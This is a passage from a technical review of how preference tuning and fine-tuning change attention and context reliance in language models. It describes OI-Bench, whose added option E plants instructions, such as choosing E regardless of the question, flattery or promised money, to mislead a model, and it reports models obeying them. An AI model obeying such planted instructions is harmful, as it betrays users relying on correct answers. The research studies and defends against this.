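One of their examples shows what can go wrong later on. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The chat model works out $204, $160 and $330 and adds them correctly to $694. With the new final layer, the base model lays out the steps much as the chat model does and gets all three products right, but gives the sum as $894. The original base model also prefers an 8 as the first digit of the sum when given the chat model's correct working, so the new layer failed to correct an existing error.

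Chen and colleagues conclude that the base model with the new layer lacks the ability to reason and integrate context. A second example supports this better than a wrong digit does. Asked how many metres someone runs in a week if they do 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, the chat model answers 540. The base model with the new layer writes "3 sprints per week" and answers 180, as though the second 3 weren't in the prompt. But the frozen layers may still have carried that number to the last position in a form that a linear map couldn't use.

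### What the final-layer result establishes

In these Llama-2 models and tests, changing the readout is enough to produce the refusals and much of the other behavior tested. Refusals alone therefore don't prove that a model has learned new attention patterns.

But the experiment doesn't show that Llama-2-chat works this way. Its developers trained it through SFT and RLHF without freezing everything below the final layer, and the new layer imitates the combined result of both stages. Two networks can produce the same tokens through different computations, as the theory of the training objective already implied.

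Preference training can also change behaviour under other restrictions. The DPO experiment by Jafari and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded by training only additions to the attention matrices. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) applies DPO to one added layer and freezes the original layers and the final linear layer. If preference training can work through several parts of a network, we can't infer from success with one part which parts change when all are free to.

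Chen and colleagues left attention untouched only in the sense that they froze the matrices that compute it. The model still relied entirely on those matrices to bring the request to the last position, and the attention weights could change as soon as the new layer produced a different word. After "To find the total cost", for example, the same heads process text that the base model would not have written, and collect different information from it.

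A new final layer can even increase context reliance. It changes the log-odds between two tokens by (Δw₁ − Δw₂) · h, where h is the final hidden state and Δw₁ and Δw₂ are the rows of ΔW for those tokens. Since h depends on the prompt, so does the change. Suppose h contains a trace of the user's "I think the answer is B". If the old final layer turned that trace into 2 units of log-odds for B, a new one could turn it into 4. A readout change alone can therefore produce case 1 from the table near the start.

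### Replies to the hypothesis

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that later training adds little ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models and found that their performance on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept improving with more examples, following a power law. They therefore call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

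In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the superficial alignment hypothesis by redefining it. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, some training data or a set of new weights. They take the hypothesis to hold if pretraining makes short programs sufficient for many difficult tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Without such a program, none of their pretrained models scored above 29.6%.

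They object to the final-layer test on two grounds. Retraining the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave neither a short program nor high accuracy, and they see no reason why superficial knowledge must be linear. Both points seem right if "superficial" means "needing little new information", but they don't show where in the network a change takes place. The final matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million entries, so a replacement takes a long description even though it affects only the last step. A short prompt, by contrast, can change what information attention heads collect in every layer.

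Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, give a different result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its rate of disagreement with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models without reasoning training fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose again to around 0.3. Size does not appear to explain the disagreement, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Most of the disagreement occurred at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. Their comparison has no separate preference stage, so it is more relevant to the general hypothesis than to RLHF or DPO.

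### Few changed tokens, and what they can hide

Studies of RLVR, the stage that rewards checkable answers, give the most extreme figures, which may not carry over to preference fine-tuning, though the method of comparison is the same. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It measured how far each version's next-token distribution diverged from the base model's at every position in that version's solutions to competition problems. More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence in one version and more than 98% in the other. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions.

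The few changed tokens had a large effect on accuracy. In the version with the sparser changes, Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's choice of token where the two models diverged strongly. Changing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's choices into each of the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%.

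Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found that training changed the preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions in four pairs of smaller models, and that the new token was nearly always among the base model's top five. When they replaced the base model's token wherever the two models disagreed, they recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. This had to happen, because both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. They also ran a more informative test, replacing tokens wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking for disagreement. This fully matched the trained model in one pair and came close in another.

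The substitution experiments can't show that training made only a shallow change inside the model, even though it changes so few tokens. The trained model runs in full at every step to supply the replacement tokens, so whatever new processing it has is still used to choose them.

Output probabilities are also a poor guide to internal change when the model is confident. Suppose training halves the log-odds of the leading token over its only alternative, from 10 to 5. The token's probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The divergence measure that Meng and colleagues use would be about 0.002, out of a maximum of 0.69. A researcher would count that position as practically unchanged, despite the large change in log-odds. Much of a mathematical solution consists of such positions, where the preceding text almost determines the next symbol.

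Changing a single token may also take a lot of new processing. In the sprint problem, the difference between 180 and 540 depends on using one more number from the prompt. If a tuned model got such problems right because an attention head started to collect that number, nearly all the words in its solution could stay the same.

Akgül and colleagues produced sparse output changes through attention. They trained small additions to the query, key, value and output matrices of the base models' attention heads to imitate the models trained by reinforcement learning. With 100 training problems and additions amounting to less than 0.5% of the parameters, the base models matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning may have made its changes elsewhere, but the small share of tokens that differ, 1% to 4%, is not evidence that it left attention unchanged.

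## Comparing attention weights before and after tuning

Attention weights are easy to record in an open model, so a researcher can run the reference model and the tuned model on the same prompt and compare their weights head by head. Most published comparisons concern SFT. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison for DPO and PPO.

OI-Bench consists of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question has its four original options plus an unrelated option E, which instructs the model to choose it. One version of this option tells the model to choose E "regardless of the question or the choices" and says any other answer will score zero. Other versions cite experts, promise money or flatter the model.

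### Training a model to disregard option E

Liou and colleagues call their starting model "Base", but it is the released Qwen3-8B. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hybrid that can already reason at length before answering. It is therefore the reference model here, and any difference comes from the added preference training alone.

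Three judge models sorted responses to the altered questions by majority vote to create the training data. The preferred responses were 5,816 that identified option E as a trick and rejected it, and 1,496 that ignored it. The rejected responses were 5,816 that obeyed option E and 1,496 that were less strongly influenced by it. DPO trained on these as preference pairs. For PPO, a judge model scored Qwen's own new responses from 0 (obeys) to 3 (explicitly rejects). Both methods trained only small additions to the matrices of the attention heads and MLP blocks.

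Liou and colleagues then tested the models on 652 held-out questions and on two other tasks with an added misleading option: judging which of two responses is better and picking the right software tool. Their "attack success rate" counts answers that change from right to wrong when the misleading option is added, even if the model picks a different wrong option.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy without E | Accuracy with E | Attack success rate | Same, judging responses | Same, picking tools |
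| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.130 |
| After DPO | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.154 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| After PPO | 0.793 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

Both methods helped, though only modestly on the multiple-choice questions. The attack success rate is an imperfect measure of obedience. The released model was about as accurate with option E as without it, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of those changes are probably due to instability, since any extra text can change a close decision. A system prompt warning the model about bait options raised the attack success rate to 0.313, although Liou and colleagues point out that such a defence may reduce how often the model picks E.

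The study measured attention at the last token before the answer. It computed an "attention norm" for each option in every head, then subtracted the average for options A to D from the value for E. A positive difference means the head collects more from E than from a typical real option. In the released model, the difference was strongly positive in several heads in the deep layers, but it was much smaller there after PPO.

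DPO had a similar overall effect, but it left E's advantage concentrated in a smaller set of the deep heads, whereas PPO weakened that advantage fairly evenly across them. Attention to the original options also shifted under both methods, and Liou and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusted attention across all the options rather than only to E. They present these results as normalised heatmaps without summary figures, so the size of the changes is hard to judge.

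### Why attention to option E might have fallen

Preference tuning may have made the model more robust by reducing the heads' attention to the misleading instruction, but the measurements are also compatible with other explanations.

One is that the models were processing different text. Qwen3-8B often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "the last token before the answer" comes after that reasoning. Liou and colleagues do not say whether they gave all three models the same reasoning or let each write its own. If each wrote its own, the released model may have just written that following the instruction in E is safest, while the tuned model may have written that E looks like a trick and the answer is D. The same model would attend differently after those two passages, even with no change to its weights. The PPO reward also included a small bonus for responses with reasoning and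 a large penalty for those without, so tuning may have changed how often the model reasons.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The prompt requires the model to finish by repeating the letter and text of its chosen option. A head that copies the chosen option would draw on E when the model had already chosen E, and on D when it had chosen D. If tuning changed the decision elsewhere in the network, this head would draw less on E without having changed. Copying can't easily explain everything, though, because the released Qwen3-8B picked E only 8% to 16% of the time across the full benchmark, depending on the type of instruction, yet its deep heads still favoured E. How much copying matters depends on which prompts the heatmaps average over, which the paper does not specify.

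The appendix describes the measured quantities as contribution norms, which depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Since the training could alter the value and output matrices, attention to E could appear to fall even if every attention weight stayed the same. The deep heads that most favoured E were also among those with the largest outputs overall, so any differences would tend to be most visible in those heads.

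Option E is also usually much longer than the real options, and it comes last, so its tokens can collect information from the question and all four alternatives. By the deep layers, a head that attends to E's position may be reading some of that earlier information. This makes the fall in attention after tuning harder to interpret, although it doesn't explain the fall, because the prompt was presumably the same for all three models. A control with a harmless fifth option of similar length would help separate attention to the instruction from attention to the last item on a list.

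Most importantly, Liou and colleagues did not intervene on attention, so they did not show that the change caused the robustness. They could have tested this by restoring the old attention weights in the tuned model and checking whether it became easier to mislead. Zhu and colleagues used better controls on the same model in their study of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They ran the versions from before and after training on identical responses and also intervened on individual attention heads.

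OI-Bench is therefore good evidence that DPO and PPO can change how much a model's attention heads draw from a particular part of the prompt, at least if the models were given the same text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference tuning, because the preference pairs were chosen specifically to train the model to ignore that part.

### Comparisons from supervised fine-tuning

Studies of SFT can't show what preference fine-tuning does, but some use controls that OI-Bench lacks, and others show how attention maps can mislead.

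Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, studied preferences in the everyday sense. For example, a user says early in a conversation that they don't like jazz, and many messages later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to imitate responses that respect such statements, then measured what share of the response tokens' attention went to the user's stated preference. Across 100 examples on topics absent from training, that share rose consistently, by up to 4.97%.

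Their measurement starts from the tokens of the response, which raises the same problem of differing text. A model writing "Since you don't enjoy jazz" will naturally attend to the sentence about jazz. The result could mean that the model has learned to look for the user's preference, or that it has learned to mention the preference and attends to it as a by-product.

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues found that models were worse at following preferences that users had revealed only indirectly, for example by choosing one option from a list. Yet they saw no obvious difference between Mistral's attention to direct and indirect statements. They suggest that the difficulty lies in inferring the preference, through mechanisms that attention plots may not show.

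In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) controlled for the text by feeding the same English sentences to LLaMA and to Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA with supervised tuning. They then measured how far the models' attention distributions diverged. Any two models will differ somewhat, so they used as a baseline the divergence between two versions of Vicuna 13B that shared their training data and differed only in small technical details. Among the tuned models at 7 and 13 billion parameters, only Vicuna 13B diverged from LLaMA by more than this baseline. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention more than supervised tuning did.

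When Gao and colleagues put an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before each sentence, attention within the sentence shifted in all the models. The shift became smaller in the deeper layers of the original LLaMA but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of random words did not have this effect. Tuning may therefore have little effect on how a model processes plain text and a larger effect on how it processes text after an instruction. If so, comparing attention on ordinary sentences would miss most of the change.

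Their method could also have hidden some changes. They averaged the heads in each layer, so if one head's attention to a word rose and another's fell by the same amount, the average would not change. The sentences were only about ten words long and contained no user opinion or harmful request, which are the parts of a prompt where preference tuning is most likely to change attention.

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked models to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most released instruct models did this worse than their base models. The attention comparison involves only the instruct models, so it does not show whether tuning changed attention. Wang and colleagues ran each instruct model with and without its chat template, the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant. Adding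 the template reduced attention to the user's tokens and made retrieval worse. Retrieval mostly recovered when they removed the template, so tuning had not destroyed the ability.

The attention result comes from a single head in one middle layer, chosen because it gave the most weight to the user's text in the run without the template. A head chosen this way is likely to score lower in the other condition, so some of the fall may be a selection effect. Attention to the user's text also fell in Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but several of these models still retrieved the sentence perfectly at the lengths in question, so the fall had no measurable effect on their retrieval.

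Wang and colleagues also tested causation, unlike the other studies in this section that compare attention maps before and after tuning. They raised the attention to user tokens in one head per layer of two Llama-2 chat models. In the 13B model, retrieval rose from 0.921 to 0.938, compared with 0.958 without the template. This recovered a little under half of the loss, which is probably an optimistic figure because they chose the strength of the intervention on the same task. On a reading test that also requires arithmetic, both models got slightly worse. Attention to user tokens seems to explain only part of the poor retrieval. Because the Llama-2 chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, results from these two models don't show which stage introduced the problem.

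A small planning experiment suggests that the training method can affect attention even when the task stays the same. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a transformer with one layer and one head learned to find paths through a network. During supervised fine-tuning, its attention to the destination peaked quickly and then declined. With two reinforcement learning methods, that attention kept rising, and in one case it exceeded 95%. The paper used the same set of paths for all of these measurements. However, this model has to gather information through its only head, whereas a chat model has hundreds of heads that can compensate for each other.

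### Is attention an explanation?

Doubts about using attention maps to explain a model's output predate chat models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes if the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights for individual inputs, and frequently found some that looked completely different but gave almost the same prediction. They argued that if two very different maps support the same answer, neither can be the reason for it.

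Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that searching for alternative weights one input at a time ignores the rest of the network, which computes its attention weights from the text and learned to do so while its other parts were being trained. An artificial alternative is therefore weak evidence about what a trained model does. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. As a baseline, they measured how much attention varies between training runs that differ only in random seed. On some tasks, they found that a network with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so the weights could hardly explain much in those cases.

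Part of their objection doesn't apply to comparisons before and after tuning. Both sets of weights come from trained models that computed them in the normal way, so the difference between them isn't artificial. But the difference may still have no effect on the output, which is Jain and Wallace's concern.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline also matters here. Suppose DPO moves 5% of a head's attention away from the user's opinion. This would be impressive if repeated runs with other seeds, or runs on unrelated preference pairs, moved only 0.5%, but not if they moved 6%. Gao and colleagues' two versions of Vicuna served roughly this purpose, while Liou and colleagues report nothing equivalent.

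### Value vectors and attention sinks

Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, keeps tokens that contribute almost nothing from looking important. But length ignores direction, so two tokens with long vectors pointing in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel each other out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore multiplies the attention weight by the length of the value vector relative to the head's output, and by the cosine of the angle between the value vector and that output. The contributions add up to 1, and a token whose value vector points against the output has a negative contribution. This describes a head's output better than length alone, but it doesn't show whether that output favours answer B or answer C, which depends on the later layers.

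Attention sinks create a different difficulty, because leaving them out of the comparison can hide a change. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to a sink with a value vector of zero, 0.3 to the user's "B" and 0.2 to the question. Tuning then raises the sink's weight to 0.75 and halves the other two. The head's output keeps its direction but halves in length, which is a case of gating. A researcher who leaves out the sink and rescales the remaining weights gets 0.6 and 0.4 both before and after tuning, and wrongly concludes that the head did not change. Gao and colleagues rescaled in this way after dropping the token at the start of the text, a common sink. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) had warned against drawing conclusions only from attention between ordinary words if the special tokens matter too.

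Including the sink can mislead in the opposite direction. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained a small eight-layer model with two different objectives, keeping everything else the same. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the model had to make a prediction at every position, but only 4.9% when it had to predict just the final answer. Recall was almost identical, at 32.0% and 33.3%. With the first objective, the first token's share also ranged from 9% to 46% across random seeds. These models were trained from scratch, so preference tuning is unlikely to have as large an effect, but attention can clearly shift a lot with hardly any change in performance.

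Tuned models also have sinks. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own attention to decide how much each token of a response should count in DPO. The researchers first had to correct for a sink at the start of the response, which took 12.55% of the attention within the response in an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and 8.25% in Meta's instruct version. The difference may not be an effect of preference tuning, because the two models come from different recipes and were judging different responses. A correction that works for one model family may not suit another, since *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different architectures.

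### Different weights, same output

Attention weights can change without affecting a head's output even if no sink is involved. In this invented example, each token's content has only two dimensions:

| Token | Content f(x) | Weight before tuning | Weight after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's "B" | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A word in the question | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A later token | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
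| Head's output | | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The weight on the user's letter falls by three quarters, but the later layers receive exactly the same vector from this head. Weighting by length doesn't fix this mismatch, because the figure for the letter still falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The three-factor measure also falls, from 0.4 to 0.1.

In a long enough prompt, a head's attention weights can always change without changing its output. If the content vectors have 128 dimensions, a common size for one head, some small redistribution of the weights does this in any prompt with more than 129 tokens. Most redistributions would still alter the output, and the training signal does not directly favour those that don't. Redistributions that preserve the output are more likely to arise in part, as side effects of changes that training makes for other reasons.

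The example also shows that an unchanged output on one prompt doesn't reveal how much the head relies on the user's letter. Suppose a researcher changes the letter so that its content goes from (2, 0) to (0, 0). If the later token is unrelated to the letter, the output becomes (0.2, 1) before tuning and (0.8, 1) after it, so tuning has made the head much less sensitive to the letter. But the later token's original content, (1, 1), is the average of the other two, so it may have collected that content from them in an earlier layer. Its content then becomes (0, 1), and the output is (0, 1) both before and after tuning. The head still depends on the letter just as much, but more of that dependence runs through the later token. The attention map on the original prompt is the same whether or not the later token depends on the letter, so only a change to the prompt can distinguish the two cases.

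## Testing reliance on the prompt by scoring or changing the input

Researchers have two ways to measure how much an output depends on part of the prompt without using attention weights. A counterfactual test changes that part, for example by deleting the user's opinion or swapping an image, and measures how the output changes. Attribution leaves the prompt unchanged and scores each token's contribution to the output. Attribution covers the whole prompt at once, but the scores depend on how the method divides credit among tokens.

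### Integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

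Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros for each token. The score for the i-th number in the input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output to be explained, such as the probability of answer B, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. In words, the method averages the gradient for that number along the line and multiplies it by how far the number moved. A token's score is the sum over all the numbers in its vector.

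Integrated gradients scores for a prompt add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output on the prompt x minus its output on a baseline input x′. This property is called completeness. The method also gives the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if their internals differ. It can therefore measure how much a model relies on the context, but it can't detect internal changes that leave the outputs unchanged.

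Completeness means that two models can get different scores only because one is more confident. If the baseline blanks out only the user's "I think the answer is B", that sentence's score equals the change in F it causes. When F is a probability, this score, like any gap between probabilities, can shrink just because tuning made the model surer of B whether or not the sentence is present. Using log-odds for F avoids this.

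Log-odds can still mislead. If tuning doubles all of a model's log-odds, every token's score doubles, and a researcher who looked only at the user's sentence would mistake this for greater deference. Dividing each score by the total removes this effect, but the total can be close to zero when positive and negative scores cancel. It is safer to compare the result with a control sentence, such as the one Yao and colleagues used, which mentions the letter without endorsing it.

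### Attribution before and after tuning

In an early comparison of this kind, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a gradient-based method to score prompt words before and after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They concluded that tuning helps a model recognise the instruction in a prompt and keeps its response dependent on that instruction throughout. This is a change in what the output relies on, but SFT can produce it without preference data. Such comparisons also need to account carefully for the model's confidence, because SFT makes instruction-following responses much more probable.

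Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used attribution scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. They prompted released Llama instruct models to answer multiple-choice questions and then write five explanations of each answer. For each question, they estimated how much each prompt token contributed to the answer and to each explanation. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the explanation whose token ranking best matched the answer's over the one whose ranking matched it least.

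On commonsense questions, the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.18 to 0.21 after DPO. SFT on only the preferred explanations lowered it to 0.11. These scores came from LIME, which blanks out random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the effects. Most of the gain remained when the original model supplied the answers and the tuned model supplied only the explanations, so DPO probably changed mainly the explanations. A different explanation will depend on different words in the prompt, even if the model is unchanged.

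The improvements also mostly did not carry over from LIME to integrated gradients, or vice versa. Admoni and colleagues ranked the same explanations with both methods and describe the overall agreement as moderate, but the two rankings had the same top explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, which is what picking at random would give. A claim that tuning made a model "rely more" on certain words should therefore hold under more than one method.

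### Sentiment drift in summaries

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to be an attribution study of preference training. It compares SFT models with versions further trained by PPO or DPO to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The sentiment of the summaries varied less after either method, and three annotators who compared 50 pairs found the RLHF summaries more neutral than the SFT ones.

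However, the study's "policy attribution" assigns training updates to parts of the loss, such as the reward and the KL penalty. It doesn't score the words in the source text, so it can't show whether an angry post influences its summary less after tuning. The formula is also questionable because it resembles integrated gradients but multiplies a change in the model's parameters by a derivative with respect to a token's log-probability, so the completeness property of integrated gradients doesn't apply.

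The results raise further doubts. A larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, whose sentiment variance was 0.210. But under PPO, the variance moved further from that value as β increased, falling from 0.184 at a β of 0.05 to 0.121 at 0.1 and 0.073 at 0.2. DPO showed the same pattern. Krasitskii and colleagues also say the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words, but their table appears to show that 82% of the penalty's own attribution is negative. The table lists 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's limit on update size. Together the three figures exceed 100%, so 82% can't be the penalty's share of the total.

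The study is weak evidence that preference training flattens the tone of summaries, and almost no evidence about reliance on the prompt. A better test would be to change "furious" to "pleased" in a post and measure, both before and after tuning, how much this edit shifts the log-odds of an angry and a cheerful summary.

### When DPO learns nothing from the image

Models that take both images and text allow a clear counterfactual test, because a researcher can remove the image and keep the question. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this during training. They applied DPO to Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image-text model that had already been through SFT, using 10,000 preference pairs about images. They then repeated the training with every image deleted. On MMHalBench, which tests whether a model invents things that aren't in a picture, the version trained without images did about as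 well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

The model trained with DPO had apparently learned to prefer some kinds of response regardless of the image, which the researchers call an "unconditional preference". This is the reward s(y) from the discussion of the training objective, which at the optimum would leave the image's effect on the log-odds unchanged. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that DPO may also make a model more likely to ignore the image, but they can't establish that by deleting images from the training data. They would have to swap the images at test time and check whether the log-odds changed less than in the reference model.

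Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the response stays the same and the image changes:

L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|m_w, q)/π_ref(y_w|m_w, q)) − β log(π_θ(y_w|m_l, q)/π_ref(y_w|m_l, q)))

Here q is the question, y_w the preferred response, m_w the original image and m_l a random crop of it that leaves out much of the relevant detail. A preference that depends only on the response cancels in this loss, so training can lower the loss only by making the response's probability depend on the image. The method also includes a term that discourages making the preferred response less likely than it was in the reference model.

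| | Bunny-3B, score out of 6 | Bunny-3B, hallucination rate | LLaVA-7B, score out of 6 | LLaVA-7B, hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 0.58 | 2.19 | 0.57 |
| After DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 0.65 |
| After mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 2.39 | 0.54 |

Without the image pairs, Bunny scored only 2.36, so the pairs account for most of the gain. But part of that gain may have come from Bunny mentioning fewer objects, and so having fewer chances to invent one, rather than from relying more on the image. On another benchmark, the share of objects in an image that Bunny mentioned fell from 74.1% after DPO to 67.4% after mDPO.

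The image loss also lacks part of DPO's mathematical justification. The normalising term Z cancels in ordinary DPO, but here it can differ between the two images, so the loss no longer corresponds exactly to a comparison of rewards. The results show that the loss can still work as a training signal.

Later methods create image dependence in other ways. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) has the model answer without the image and uses that answer as an additional rejected response. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) selects preferred responses that are much more probable with the real image than with a blank one. *PEA-DPO* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the gain in a response's log-probability when the model receives the image as well as the text. The paper uses this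 gain to analyse how multimodal DPO can leave a model unable to distinguish the effects of a better and a worse image.

### Training a model to follow the supplied passage

The equivalent text-only test gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised such tests and found that popular models relied too heavily on memorised facts.

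Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, turned these conflicts into preference pairs. One passage says, for instance, that the English footballer Bobby Moore was American. The preferred response reasons from the passage, while the rejected one reasons from the real facts. The reference models were released instruct models, so the differences below come only from the added training. The figures are the percentages of answers to single-step questions that followed the false passage:

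| Model | Before | Special prompt, no training | After SFT | After Context-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

A fixed preference for certain words can't explain these gains, because the passage supports a different answer each time. The share of Qwen2's answers that matched neither the passage nor the facts fell from about 33% to 14%, but it should have risen if DPO had merely suppressed the remembered answer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the models had no passage to follow, changed by at most about two percentage points, so they hadn't just learned to prefer false statements. The gains also extended to a task in which the prompt states edited facts directly, where Llama-3's accuracy with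 one worked example rose from 56.8% to 71.3%.

SFT on the preferred responses alone barely changed any measure on these questions. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the goal of following the context, but their SFT run may just have been too weak for a fair comparison. Their analysis of "internal mechanisms" covers only the output probabilities of key words, so it doesn't show whether attention heads collect more information from the passage or later layers give more weight to what the heads already collected.

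### How supervised tuning changes reliance on context

Ordinary SFT doesn't steadily increase reliance on supplied text either. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three base models on general instruction data and tested them repeatedly during training with passages or instructions that contradicted what the models had learned. For Llama-2-7B, the share of responses that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. Performance on standard benchmarks, including ordinary reading comprehension, kept improving long after the fall began.

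Their explanation is that different training examples dominate at different stages of training. If the context includes the fact that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model has to use it to answer a question about her, but if the fact is about Einstein, the model may be able to answer from memory. Examples like Emmy's have a high loss at first, so they dominate early training and push the model towards the context. Once the model handles them well, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on memory. This would explain why the fall persisted after Goyal and colleagues restricted the data to examples that came with a context, since many of those contexts contained nothing the model hadn't already learned.

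Average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about it. Their main measure counts answers, so it can't distinguish a weaker effect of the passage from a stronger preference for the remembered answer.

Other SFT studies also suggest that the training data matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues, whose retrieval tests showed a decline after instruction tuning, found that few examples in three common instruction datasets depend on text supplied by the user. They suggest that models learn from such data to give that text less weight. By contrast, Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with supplied context depend more on it and less on stored knowledge.

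A comparison of released models suggests that the whole tuning process can weaken one simple use of context. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had 15 models sort words into living and nonliving things. Each target word appeared four times, with other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. By the fourth appearance, the log-odds of the right answer had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model. They rose less in most instruct models and fell in two. In most instruct models, but not in the base models, the gains also shrank as more words separated the repetitions.

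Much of the base models' gain probably came from copying the earlier answer, since replacing those answers with dots reduced the gain by about 85%. Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the gain. This reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62 in the Llama-3 base model, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruct version, the gain barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. But attention hardly predicted the gain in instruct models, so the ranking may have picked heads almost at random, and other heads could still have been producing the gain.

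Only the instruct models received the prompts inside a chat template, which could explain some of the difference. Ren and Wang also acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

### How far the preference pairs set the direction

In the controlled experiments, DPO increased reliance on part of the prompt when the model needed that part to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. It needed the passage for Context-DPO's pairs and the image for mDPO's additional pairs. With ordinary image preference data, the model seemed able to separate good responses from bad ones without using the images, which then made little difference to the result. The pairs that Liou and colleagues built from OI-Bench instead rewarded the model for disregarding an instruction in the prompt. DPO has no general tendency to make models more or less attentive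 to context.

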